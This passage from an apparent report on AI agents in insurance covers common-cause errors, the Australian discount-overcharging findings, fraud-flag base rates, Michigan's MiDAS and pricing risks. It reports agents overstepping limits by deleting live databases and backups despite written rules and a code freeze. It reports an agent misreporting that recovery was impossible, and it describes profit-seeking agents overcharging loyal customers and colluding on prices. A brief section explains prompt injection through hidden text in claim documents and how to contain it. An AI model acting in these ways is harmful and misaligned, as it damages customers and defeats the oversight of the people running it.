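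An agent that makes no random slips can still get many policies wrong if someone has added a badly worded instruction, such as one that makes it drop any second driver under 25. If the agent processes 40,000 policies a night and 8% have such a driver, it gets 3,200 wrong on the first night and 9,600 after three. This is a common-cause error, because all the wrong policies result from the same instruction. The agent already follows that instruction exactly, so running it more carefully would not help.

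Average accuracy can be the same for random slips and for a bad instruction of this kind. Suppose that such an instruction gets through on one night in 16 and that the insurer fixes it the next morning. Over 16 nights, the agent gets 3,200 policies wrong, an average of 200 a night. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, the same as for the agent with random slips. An insurer whose agent makes random slips could expect between about 170 and 230 errors almost every night, and could hire enough staff to fix them. The other insurer has 15 nights without errors and then one night that leaves 3,200 customers with the wrong cover. A test on any of those 15 nights would show 100% accuracy.

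The average also doesn't show which customers the errors affect. Random errors are spread across all customers, while the bad instruction harms every family with a young driver and nobody else. With the bad instruction, the agent still gets 92% of policies right on its worst night, but it gets every policy in the affected group wrong.

Common-cause errors can be easier to find than random ones. A reviewer who checks 50 random renewals each morning has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one of the 3,200 errors, compared with about 22% for the 200 random slips. But the reviewer has to know the right result, because someone who checks the renewals against the faulty instruction will approve them all. Errors that affect only rare policy features are also harder to find. If the instruction affects one policy in a thousand, the same check has less than a 5% chance of catching the error on a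 given day.

Agents are more prone to common-cause errors than a team of clerks. Clerks will misread an ambiguous email in different ways, and some will ask a colleague, but copies of one agent share the same model and instructions, so they are likely to misread it in much the same way. Different insurers can share the problem if they depend on the same vendor, as Imsirovic warned. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. That figure is not specific to insurance. The lead author also works for a company that insures AI agents, which gains if people take such risks seriously, but the basic point about shared models doesn't depend on the exact figure.

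### What ASIC found in Australia

Insurers made common-cause errors long before they had AI agents. In October 2021, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) told insurers to check whether customers had received the discounts they were promised. Eleven companies with 68% of the market then tested about 2,000 promises on more than 500 products. ASIC estimated that they had overcharged 5.6 million customers by more than A$815 million on more than 6.5 million policies. That averages about A$125 a policy, an amount few customers would notice without knowing how the insurer calculated their price.

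Nearly half of the money, more than A$379 million, came from problems with price floors, which stop a premium from falling below a set level. In ASIC's example, the premium is $100, the insurer promises a 10% discount, and the floor is $95. If the program applies the discount first, the price falls to $90 and the floor raises it to $95, so the customer gets half of the promised discount. If the program checks the floor first, the $100 premium is above it, so the customer gets the full discount and pays $90. The two versions differ only in the order of these steps, and the wrong order affects every customer whose discounted price falls below the floor.

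Not all of the A$815 million was accidental. A single pricing rule at Insurance Australia Limited, which limited how far a renewal price could fall from one year to the next, kept more than 600,000 customers from getting their full discounts between March 2014 and September 2019. ASIC's *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023) reports that the judge found the company had intentionally designed and approved the rule, partly because of the profit it might lose without it.

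Other failures were closer to the administrative errors that an agent might make. One insurer's system sometimes applied the wrong no-claims discount if someone changed the record of who was at fault shortly before renewal. Staff corrected the discount by hand only after a customer asked about it. At another insurer, a review of one call found that the company had failed to apply discount codes from the start of some home policies. This led to the discovery of a wider problem worth an estimated A$3.4 million.

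ASIC also measured how long insurers took to notice breaches. The median was 52 days, and 63 of the 423 reports with usable dates (about 15%) took a year or more. Insurers had missed 35 breaches for over five years. These figures probably make detection look faster than it was, because another 181 reports lacked the necessary dates and the data cannot include breaches that nobody has found. At the hypothetical insurer above, a faulty instruction that went unnoticed for 52 nights would affect 166,400 policies.

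Insurers could not rely on customers to notice pricing errors because, as ASIC points out, customers usually can't check whether a price is correct. Even some insurers' own employees had missed out on staff discounts. ASIC considers complaints a useful warning sign but no substitute for controls designed to detect errors. The same probably applies to errors made by AI agents, since wrong cover gives a customer even less to notice than a wrong price.

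Poor records made the errors harder to trace. In one insurer's data, about 12.5 million of 13.5 million manual price overrides had no recorded reason, so the reviewer could not verify them. Another insurer tried to recalculate a sample of old home insurance prices and could match what the customer had paid in only 60% of cases. An agent that changes policies without recording why would create the same problem, adding to any gaps left by the insurer's old systems.

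With an agent, as in the cases ASIC found, a single wrong rule can affect many policies and go unnoticed for a long time. The ASIC findings do not show how often an agent would make such errors, because they mostly involved conventional software, old systems and manual work. Conventional software normally gives the same result when someone runs it again, but an agent may not, which makes some of its errors harder to reproduce.

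### When an agent deletes live data

At the regulators' August 2026 meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada argued that an insurer can correct false information a chatbot gives a customer, but might never recover if an agent permanently deletes its claims data to free storage space. He compared such a deletion to the July 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty update disabled the computers of airlines and other large companies. His example was hypothetical, but something similar had already happened outside insurance.

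PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some rental companies could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars.

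Most of the detail comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to solve this with an access token, a kind of password for software, that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose. The token gave broad access to the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data and the backups, without having to confirm the deletion. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, supports the central point by reproducing the single command that requested the deletion.

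Early reports described a permanent loss, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. Railway later restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's website had given customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. Insurers should check for similar gaps, because a warning on a clerk's screen does not protect records from an agent that reaches the system another way.

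The agent also had written safety rules, which did not stop it. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", as The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) reports. (A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work.) He had an interest in blaming the tools rather than his own company's setup, but the events support him on this point, because the token made the deletion possible regardless of the agent's instructions.

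An earlier case shows why an insurer shouldn't rely on an agent's account of its own mistake. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then claimed that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. But Replit's documentation described a way to return an app and its database to an earlier state, as The Stack (2025) pointed out.

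Both companies were small, and their agents were writing software, not changing policies. A large insurer would normally have better backups and stricter controls on who can delete data, so these cases are weak evidence of how likely such a deletion is at an insurer. But they show that an agent with an ordinary task can delete live data if its access allows it, and that instructions alone are not a reliable barrier. An insurer could face the same danger from a coding agent that maintains its claims system, even if the agents that serve customers cannot delete anything.

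They also complicate Stolyarov's contrast. PocketOS recovered its data from another copy, so a deletion is irreversible only if no usable copy remains. A chatbot's false answer is easy to correct only until someone relies on it. If a homeowner hears that her policy covers floods and buys no other cover, a correction after the flood comes too late. Stolyarov's point about scale still holds, because the wrong answer harms one household, while the lost claims data could affect every customer with an open claim.

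Even after restoring a good backup, an insurer would still have to update the records. If it restores the previous night's copy of the claims database at three in the afternoon, the copy will not include the payments it made that morning. The restored records will show those claims as unpaid, and an agent that resumes work from those records could pay them a second time.

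## Errors in fraud investigation

A false accusation of fraud is harder to undo than a mistake in a policy record, which the insurer can usually fix by correcting the record and paying what it owes. An insurer that suspects fraud may refuse the customer's claim, cancel her policy and report her to the authorities, and other insurers that hear of the accusation may refuse to cover her. An AI agent could do much of the work that leads to an accusation, and it would often start from a fraud flag that is more likely to be wrong than right.

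### From a flag to an accusation

Insurance fraud ranges from inventing an accident to adding an old dent to a genuine claim. Suppose the son from the earlier example reports his accident four days late, and a predictive model flags the claim, partly because of the delay. The flag means only that the claim resembles past suspicious ones.

An investigator then gathers evidence, for example by comparing the photographs with the garage's description of the damage and searching for an earlier claim for the same dent. Next he questions the family, who may have a simple explanation for the delay, such as the son being in hospital. The insurer then decides whether to pay. If the investigator still suspects fraud, he may refer the case to a specialist team. Many US states also require insurers to report suspected fraud to a state agency.

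When people investigate fraud, a case often passes from one person to another, and each can question what the last one concluded. An agent that does several steps carries the initial suspicion through all of them. It receives the fraud score before it opens the photographs, the score influences the questions it writes, and it summarises the answers for whoever decides the claim. It may also hold the payment at the start, which hurts a family that needs its car repaired before the investigation is even finished.

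An agent can also investigate more customers than a human team can. A team with time for 1,000 cases a year has to pick the most suspicious ones, while an agent can open a file on every customer the model flags, including thousands the team would have left alone.

The EU's AI Act does not list fraud detection as high-risk, but US examiners can ask insurers about it. Version 5.0 of the NAIC's draft supplement has a separate row for fraud, waste and abuse, where an insurer reports how many AI systems it uses for that work.

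### Why most flags can be false

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 flagged claims, 1,800 (about 27%) are fraudulent, and the rest come from honest customers. The model catches 90% of frauds, but honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. A manager who hears the 90% figure might mistake it for the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent.

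The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. If the base rate were 10% instead of 2%, about 67% of the flagged claims would be fraudulent. An insurer can't know its base rate exactly, because its records don't show undetected fraud.

A flag that is right 27% of the time is still useful, because only 2% of all claims are fraudulent. It justifies a closer look at the claim but not an accusation, and an agent can make it look like much stronger evidence than it is.

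An agent can overestimate the chance of fraud by counting the same fact twice. The model flagged the son's claim partly because he reported it late. If the agent then reads the file and lists the late report as a further ground for suspicion, it is counting evidence that the flag already reflects. A fraudulent claim is 18 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (90% against 5%), so a flag raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 27%. If the agent started from 27% and multiplied the odds by 18 again, it would put the chance at 87%.

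The agent can also go wrong by looking only for evidence that supports the fraud flag. Suppose it checks 20 unrelated details of each flagged claim, and each detail has a 5% chance of looking odd even if the claim is honest. It will find at least one oddity in about 64% of the honest claims, or roughly 3,100 of the 4,900. Even if it also finds something in every fraudulent claim, only 36% of the customers it reports will have committed fraud. The files would make fraud seem much more likely than that, because each would contain a flag and a specific suspicious detail.

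A single check that could clear the customer can remove most honest claims from a fraud investigation. Suppose an insurer is investigating 4,900 honest claims and 1,800 fraudulent ones, and the garage's records support the customer's story in 80% of the honest claims and 5% of the fraudulent ones. If the insurer drops the claims that the records support, 980 honest claims and 1,710 fraudulent ones remain, so the fraudulent share rises from about 27% to about 64%. An agent instructed to "find evidence of fraud" may never make that check.

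These errors can also carry over to the next model if the insurer records the agent's fraud findings as confirmed and uses them as training data. The new model will then learn to flag more customers like the ones the agent wrongly accused.

### MiDAS, Michigan's automated fraud system

Michigan once let software flag suspected unemployment insurance fraud and impose penalties without anyone checking. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The aims included better customer service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017).

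MiDAS was conventional software, not an AI agent. It had no language model and did not choose its own next step, but it carried out several steps of an investigation in a row, from identifying a suspicious case to deciding that the person had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the system's conclusions and that the system had automatically imposed large fines. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, which Government Technology describes as the highest in the country, and the agency could collect it from people's wages and tax refunds.

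Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits for about six months after leaving his job. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused him of intentionally misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested in time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It did not conclude that he had been entitled to the benefits until September 2015, after reviewing the information he had sent. It later returned his money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts these facts and also describes the case of Teddy Broe. He told the agency that he had missed its messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. By the time he appealed, he owed more than $8,000, and the agency took his tax refunds before it decided in his favour.

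#### How many people it wrongly accused

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

In other cases, the computer raised the suspicion but staff then became involved and contacted the claimant, as the agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). These appear to be most or all of the roughly 28,000 cases in a later review. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it had checked that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Even with staff involved, nearly half of the accusations checked were wrong. Human involvement may still have helped,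 although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways.

The agency eventually put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). If they all came from the 53,633 flagged cases, about three-quarters of the flags were wrong, close to the 73% in the example above. Investigators with time to check every name could have used such a list, but Michigan mistakenly treated it as a list of people who owed penalties.

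#### What the auditors found

Michigan's auditor general published two critical audits in 2016. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Open Minds applies the resulting 92% error rate to the whole system, which goes too far because innocent people were probably more likely to appeal. But the state's own review of a different set of cases found almost the same error rate.

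Appeals were also a slow way to correct errors. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports, though it had started growing before MiDAS launched. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit. In the second audit, the auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so some could not appeal in time. A low number of appeals would therefore have been poor evidence that the accusations were right.

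Michigan never explained publicly why MiDAS made so many errors. Government Technology reported that records pointed to a data problem that officials should have known about more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that problems had occurred when the agency converted data from its old mainframe.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for the problem. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a fund, made up mostly of fines for fraud, that grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. The growth started before MiDAS and does not prove that anyone wanted false accusations. A private insurer is in a similar position because it saves money on every claim it refuses.

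#### The lawsuits and the settlement

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It later settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that put its new practices in writing, and announced the agreement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

Bauserman's own lawsuit took much longer. He sued on behalf of everyone in his position, arguing that the state had violated due process by taking their property without proper notice and a chance to be heard. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held four to three that people can claim damages from the state for such a violation. At that stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether they were.

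The parties agreed on a $20 million settlement three months later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared it, according to Bridge Michigan, an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees. The settlement covered only people who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves, some of whom had waited almost ten years, so most of the 40,000 got nothing from it.

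The constitutional argument would not work against a private insurer, which instead has duties under its contracts and the state claims laws. The practical lesson still applies, because MiDAS needed very little intelligence to do its damage, only the authority to accuse and penalise people. A modern agent might do better because it can read a claimant's explanation, whereas the plaintiffs said that MiDAS gave the agency no way to consider their evidence. But an agent can also write a fluent, detailed justification for a wrong accusation, which could make the error harder for a reviewer to spot.

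### Unequal scrutiny and *Huskey v. State Farm*

False flags can affect some customers much more than others. Suppose half of the 100,000 claims come from the city and half from the suburbs, with the same fraud rate in both. The model again catches 90% of the frauds in each area, but it flags 8% of the honest claims from the city and 2% of those from the suburbs. The insurer still sees 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 false ones in total, but an honest customer in the city is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in the suburbs. Flags are correct 48% of the time in the suburbs but only 19% of the time in the city. An agent that treats all flags alike will wrongly suspect far more people in the city, and if neighbourhood is a proxy for race, it will create a racial disparity.

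Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm, a large US home and car insurer, in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, and a second homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined the case in 2023. They allege that a program State Farm used to predict fraud was biased against Black homeowners, who then had to do more to get their claims paid, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. Their case relies on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more, even if nobody intended it to.

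Their main published evidence is a 2021 YouGov survey of about 800 Black and white homeowners with State Farm policies. Bailey reports in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that the survey found large racial differences in how long claims took, how much paperwork customers had to submit and how often they had to deal with the company. The survey is evidence of unequal treatment, but it can't show that software caused it. Adjusters could have treated people differently without any algorithm, or the claims could have differed.

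State Farm denies the allegations and argues that they lack support. When the case began, a spokesperson told Carrier Management that the suit "does not reflect the values we hold at State Farm" and that the company was dedicated to paying what it owes promptly.

In September 2023, the judge dismissed some of the claims but allowed one under the Fair Housing Act to continue. She found that the homeowners had plausibly alleged a connection between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities (Bloomberg Government, *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms*, 2023). The allegations were strong enough to investigate but had not been proved.

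The parties then argued over what State Farm should have to disclose. In February 2024, another judge in the case noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He limited the first stage of disclosure to the algorithmic tools State Farm used to separate suspicious or complex claims from simple ones, and told the parties to identify those tools before examining them in depth. The complaint cites Duck Creek, a technology vendor with ties to State Farm, and its partner FRISS, which sells fraud scores, but that alone does not show that State Farm used those scores on the plaintiffs' claims. In February 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and the court had not ruled on whether State Farm had discriminated.

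An insurer should know which of its systems mark claims as suspicious before a lawsuit forces it to find out. It should also measure the overall rate of false flags and compare the rates between groups of customers. Comparing by race is difficult because many insurers don't record it and would have to estimate it from names and addresses. They can use the data they already have to compare neighbourhoods or age groups.

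### Forged documents and hidden instructions

An agent can also err by believing false evidence. Image generators can add a dent to a photograph of an undamaged car, and a language model can write the invoice for repairing it. An agent that judges documents by how they look might pay such a claim. It may even find the claim unusually convincing because the forged photograph, invoice and emails are consistent, though consistency proves little if one person produced all of them.

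The base-rate problem also affects software for detecting AI-generated images. Most photographs in claims are genuine, so even a fairly accurate detector could produce more false alarms than correct detections. Many phones sharpen pictures automatically, and an honest customer may crop or brighten a photograph to make the damage easier to see. If a detector flags these changes as forgery, the insurer could wrongly accuse the customer of fraud.

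Checking with a source the claimant does not control is usually safer. The insurer could phone the garage on a number from a public register, rather than the one on the invoice, or send someone to look at the car. These checks cost more than having an agent examine the image, so they make sense mainly for larger claims and for cases where the insurer is considering an accusation.

Someone could put text in a claim document to make the agent approve a payment or skip a check, which security researchers call prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives both the insurer's instructions and the claim file as text, and may follow instructions in the file as if they came from the insurer. The inserted text may be invisible to a person who opens the same file.

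The target could also be another customer. If the son's accident involved a second driver, that driver could submit a statement with text designed to make the agent suspect the son.

Telling the agent to ignore instructions in documents helps, but as with PocketOS's deleted database, an insurer shouldn't rely on written rules alone. It is safer to have one part of the system read the documents and pass on only a few fixed items, such as the date and the amount, with no ability to pay or refuse claims or accuse anyone of fraud. Ordinary software could then check those items against the policy and its limits. A hidden instruction might still produce a wrong amount, but it could not trigger a payment by itself.

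If the insurer finds such text, it should pass the file to a person. It shouldn't assume that the customer put the text there, because the document may have come from a garage, a clinic or someone else in the dispute.

### The case for automation

Insurers still have good reasons to automate parts of this work. Honest customers pay for fraud through their premiums. If the average claim in the example is $2,500, the 2,000 frauds would cost $5 million, and the model would flag $4.5 million of that. The insurer can also pay most of the 93,300 unflagged claims quickly. Software can compare a photograph with millions of earlier ones, which no investigator could do, and human investigators have prejudices of their own.

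The same Michigan unemployment agency later had weak controls against fraud. It paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the agency also had about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022 and had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Faster investigations would have helped the honest claimants, but only if the findings were accurate.

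Swiss Re's ClaimsGenAI produced 1,000 or more alerts in its first year. PYMNTS calls them "fraud alerts", a stronger term than Swiss Re's own, but neither company gives the share that turned out to be fraud, so the published count doesn't show how accurate the tool is. If it were as accurate as the model in the example, 1,000 alerts would contain about 270 frauds and 730 honest claims. If 80% of the alerts were right, it would be an excellent tool.

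An insurer that reports the share of fraud alerts it confirmed should also explain what it counts as confirmed. Some honest people will give up a $300 claim rather than answer a long list of questions. If the insurer records every abandoned claim as prevented fraud, the agent's success rate will rise as the agent becomes more unpleasant to deal with. A better measure would count only cases with evidence of fraud beyond the alert. The insurer should also have people investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, since it has no other good way to estimate how much fraud the system misses.

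### Safeguards before an accusation

An agent can safely do more at the start of an investigation than at the end, because wrongly asking for another photograph wastes a few minutes of a customer's time, while wrongly reporting the customer for fraud may have consequences that last for years. The safeguards below are meant for when an insurer moves from investigating a claim to accusing someone. They are based on the failures described above, and trials with AI agents have not yet shown how well they work.

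**Independent evidence.** The insurer should require evidence that doesn't come from the flag or the data behind it. Suppose an independent check finds a problem in 60% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones. Finding a problem would then raise the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent from 27% to 69%. If another check, independent of the first and equally reliable, also found a problem, the chance would rise to 93%. A second agent that reads the same file is not an independent check, particularly if it uses the same model. The insurer can also hide the fraud score from the agent that gathers evidence and instruct that agent to look for innocent explanations as well.

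The customer needs to know what the insurer suspects and which facts it is relying on. A message such as "you reported the accident four days late" lets her explain, but "we are reviewing your claim" is too vague to answer. Insurers reasonably worry about teaching fraudsters how detection works, but they can disclose the facts of her case without revealing how the model weighs them. They should also make sure the message reaches her. Broe's case shows why an unanswered message in an online account is not evidence of guilt.

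A claimant suspected of fraud should have enough time to reply before the insurer refuses the claim, puts a lasting fraud marker on her record or reports her, unless the law requires an earlier report. Someone also has to consider her reply before the insurer goes further. Bauserman answered in time, but the agency took his money before it had dealt with his answer. An agent can help by collecting the claimant's documents and setting them out beside the evidence against her, but it should pass on her own words along with any summary.

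A named person should decide whether to accuse a customer of fraud and should record the reasons. The agent's permissions should prevent it from rejecting a claim as fraudulent, adding a lasting marker or sending a report without that person's approval. A signature is not enough if the reviewer has two minutes per case or simply trusts the AI, and Michigan's reversals show that staff involvement does not guarantee a correct result. But a named person can explain the decision to the customer and answer her questions if she believes it is wrong.

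## Errors in product and price changes

A wrong product change can affect everyone who has that kind of policy, whereas a false fraud accusation harms one customer at a time. Suppose an insurer decides to raise its car insurance renewal prices by 1%, and an AI agent enters the multiplier as 1.10 instead of 1.01. A driver whose old price was £400 now pays £440 instead of £404. She can't tell what the insurer meant to charge, and she may not call to question a £40 increase. If 50,000 customers renew at that price, the insurer overcharges them by £36 each, or £1.8 million in total.

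### How a change reaches customers

Several people normally work on a product change before it reaches customers, and an agent could take over some of the work at every stage.

| Stage | What normally happens | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A product manager suggests a change, for instance because theft claims are rising | Draft the proposal |
| Actuarial work | Actuaries estimate future claims and calculate new rates | Draft the calculation |
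| Legal wording | Lawyers write or check the policy terms | Draft the clauses |
| Approval or filing | Managers approve the change, and in most US states the insurer files it with the regulator | Draft the filing |
| Configuration | Technical staff enter the rates and wording into the insurer's systems | Configure the systems |
| Release | Staff make the change live for quotes and renewals | Release the change |

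If an agent makes a mistake in a draft, the actuaries, the lawyers and the managers who approve the change all have a chance to catch it. Configuration comes after approval, so an agent that wrongly enters 1.10 then introduces an error after everyone has finished checking. Configuration therefore needs at least as much care as drafting, even though it may look like clerical work.

Software companies already offer designs for retail agents that connect to a shop's pricing system and prepare price changes for a person to approve (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*). The insurance deployments described earlier, such as Allianz's Project Nemo, do not include an agent that releases its own price changes. The evidence below therefore comes from conventional software and laboratory experiments, and invented examples show how an agent could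 cause similar errors.

### Product approval in the EU and rate filing in the US

The European Union's Insurance Distribution Directive requires insurers to approve each new product, and each significant adaptation of an existing one, before they sell it. Correcting a spelling mistake is not a significant adaptation, but removing a word from an exclusion might be. If an agent decides which of its own changes are significant, it also decides whether anyone reviews them.

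EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) links the use of AI to the detailed rules on product oversight and governance. Under these rules, insurers must test their products, monitor them after release, and choose sales channels that suit each product's intended customers. They must also document the approval process and show the records to supervisors on request. If an agent rewrites an exclusion, the insurer should therefore be able to show who approved the new text and how they tested it.

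EU law generally bars national supervisors from requiring insurers to get prices approved in advance. Most US states require insurers to file their rates for car and home insurance. In some states the insurer must wait for the regulator's approval, while in others it can use new rates as soon as it files them, or shortly before. State laws typically prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Many states also require insurers to file their policy wording.

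An insurer must charge the rates it has filed. If it filed a factor of 1.01 and its AI agent enters 1.10, the insurer breaks the law even if its claims costs would justify the higher price. Charging less than the filed rate can also be a violation. If an agent adjusted the rate table every day, the insurer would need a new filing for each change, unless the filed rules already determined how prices move.

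According to Legal 500, the optional exclusion of simple models in version 7.0 of the NAIC's supplement assumes that rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. But a filing shows only which formula the insurer submitted, not whether its live system uses it. Version 7.0 also includes a question about which material changes trigger a new approval or validation. If an insurer uses a pricing agent, a change to the agent's model or instructions should probably trigger one.

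### When live prices differ from what the insurer approved or promised

ASIC found overcharging by insurers in Australia that shows how approved, live and advertised prices can come to differ without any AI. Some insurers had no central list of the discounts they had promised, so they had to search old documents and websites to find them. Some policy documents included a discount that the insurer had never intended to give, and staff missed the error through several updates. In other cases, the maximum discount an insurer advertised was mathematically impossible to get.

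The order of calculation matters for combined discounts, as it does for price floors. Suppose a $500 policy qualifies for $50 off and 10% off. The customer pays $405 if the system subtracts the $50 first, but $400 if it applies the 10% first. If the approved document doesn't specify the order, an agent configuring the discounts might pick the wrong one. An agent can also configure the approved price correctly and still cause a breach, because it has no information about a better deal the insurer promised on its website.

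A manager who watches the average premium would probably notice the 1.10 error, since renewals would rise by 10% instead of 1%. Other errors leave the average unchanged. If an agent swaps the factors for two postcodes with 5,000 customers each, customers in one might pay £40 too much and those in the other £40 too little. ASIC expects insurers to check the prices of individual policies because it considers aggregate data unlikely to be enough.

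Customers could catch more errors if renewal documents explained the main reasons a premium has changed, as ASIC wants. A driver who reads that prices have gone up by 1% might query a bill that has gone up by 10%. If she does, the insurer can refund everyone who paid too much, but that won't help customers who were quoted the wrong price and bought worse cover elsewhere.

### How one word can change cover for everyone

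Suppose a home insurance policy covers a bicycle stolen from a garage if "the garage was locked or someone was at home". The insurer asks an agent to rewrite the policy in plain English, and the agent changes "or" to "and". Customers who lock the garage and go to work are no longer covered for the theft, although they pay the same price. The error may go unnoticed until someone's bicycle is stolen, and by then thousands of customers may have renewed on the new wording.

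If the agent has rewritten every sentence, software that compares the two versions of the policy will highlight almost everything, and a lawyer could easily miss the one change that matters. A better check is to decide a few hundred past claims under both wordings. Any claim with a different result should go to a lawyer, unless the insurer intended the difference.

Errors in wording can also cost the insurer money, since courts often interpret unclear terms in the customer's favour. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, many Australian business insurance policies excluded diseases listed under the Quarantine Act 1908. A new law had replaced that Act in 2016, but insurers had not updated the policies. In 2020, the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the exclusion did not apply to diseases listed under the new law, which included COVID-19, so insurers could not rely on it to reject COVID-19 claims.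 Insurers later defeated most of the claims in a second test case because of other terms in the policies.

An agent could have found that reference in minutes, which is a good reason to have agents check policy wording and suggest updates. It is a weaker reason to let them change the wording themselves, because a suggestion does no harm until someone accepts it.

### When an agent optimises for profit or retention

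An agent can also harm customers while doing exactly what the insurer asked. Suppose an insurer asks an agent to increase profit from renewals. Each customer pays £400, and the insurer expects to spend £320 per customer on claims and expenses. The agent tests a price of £440 on two groups of 100 customers.

| | Customers who stay at £440 | Profit at £400 if all stay | Profit at £440 |
|---|---|---|---|
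| Customers who compare prices | 60 | £8,000 | £7,200 |
| Customers who rarely compare prices | 95 | £8,000 | £11,400 |

The agent would raise the price only for customers who rarely compare prices, although they cost the same to insure as other customers. ASIC calls this a loyalty tax. In its hypothetical example, an insurer promises a long-standing customer 15% off but first sets her price 20% above what a new customer would pay. She pays 2% more than the new customer but believes the insurer has rewarded her loyalty.

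Insurers were charging renewing customers more than new ones before agents existed. ASIC cites research by Australia's competition regulator, which found that renewing customers paid on average between 7% and 24% more for home and contents insurance in 2018. The UK and Ireland have banned price walking, the practice of raising a customer's price a little at each renewal. EIOPA has said in a statement that some forms of differential pricing are incompatible with the duty to treat customers fairly. ASIC (2026) notes that some customers lack the time or confidence to negotiate at renewal, or don't realise that they can. An agent that handles those negotiations could learn to offer discounts only to people who complain.

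The agent can also discriminate through proxies, as a fraud model can. For example, long-standing customers who pay by cheque are probably older than average. EIOPA cites a European Commission example of the legal limit, in which an insurer may charge more for cars with larger engines, even though men tend to drive them, because engine size is a legitimate reason for a different price. The insurer may not base prices on the driver's height or weight, because that would mainly be a way of charging men and women differently.

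An insurer can test for such effects, but it first has to decide what counts as fair. EIOPA warns that measures of equality between groups can conflict with actuarial fairness, the principle that customers with the same risk should pay the same price. If young drivers have more accidents, charging them the same average price as older drivers would violate that principle. The retention example is easier to judge because the two groups have the same expected cost and the agent charges one group £40 more. Comparing each customer's price with her expected cost would reveal the extra charge, but a report on total profit would make the agent look successful.

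### Pricing agents that stop competing

Prices can also rise because agents at rival insurers learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable. Competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices, but in this case there is no agreement. Economists study this with a game in which sellers set prices over many rounds and cheaper sellers attract more customers. They compare the resulting prices with two benchmarks: the competitive price, which sellers would charge if they considered only their profit in the current round, and the higher monopoly price, which would maximise their combined profit.

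#### Experiments with learning algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They found that the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, then both gradually returned to high ones.

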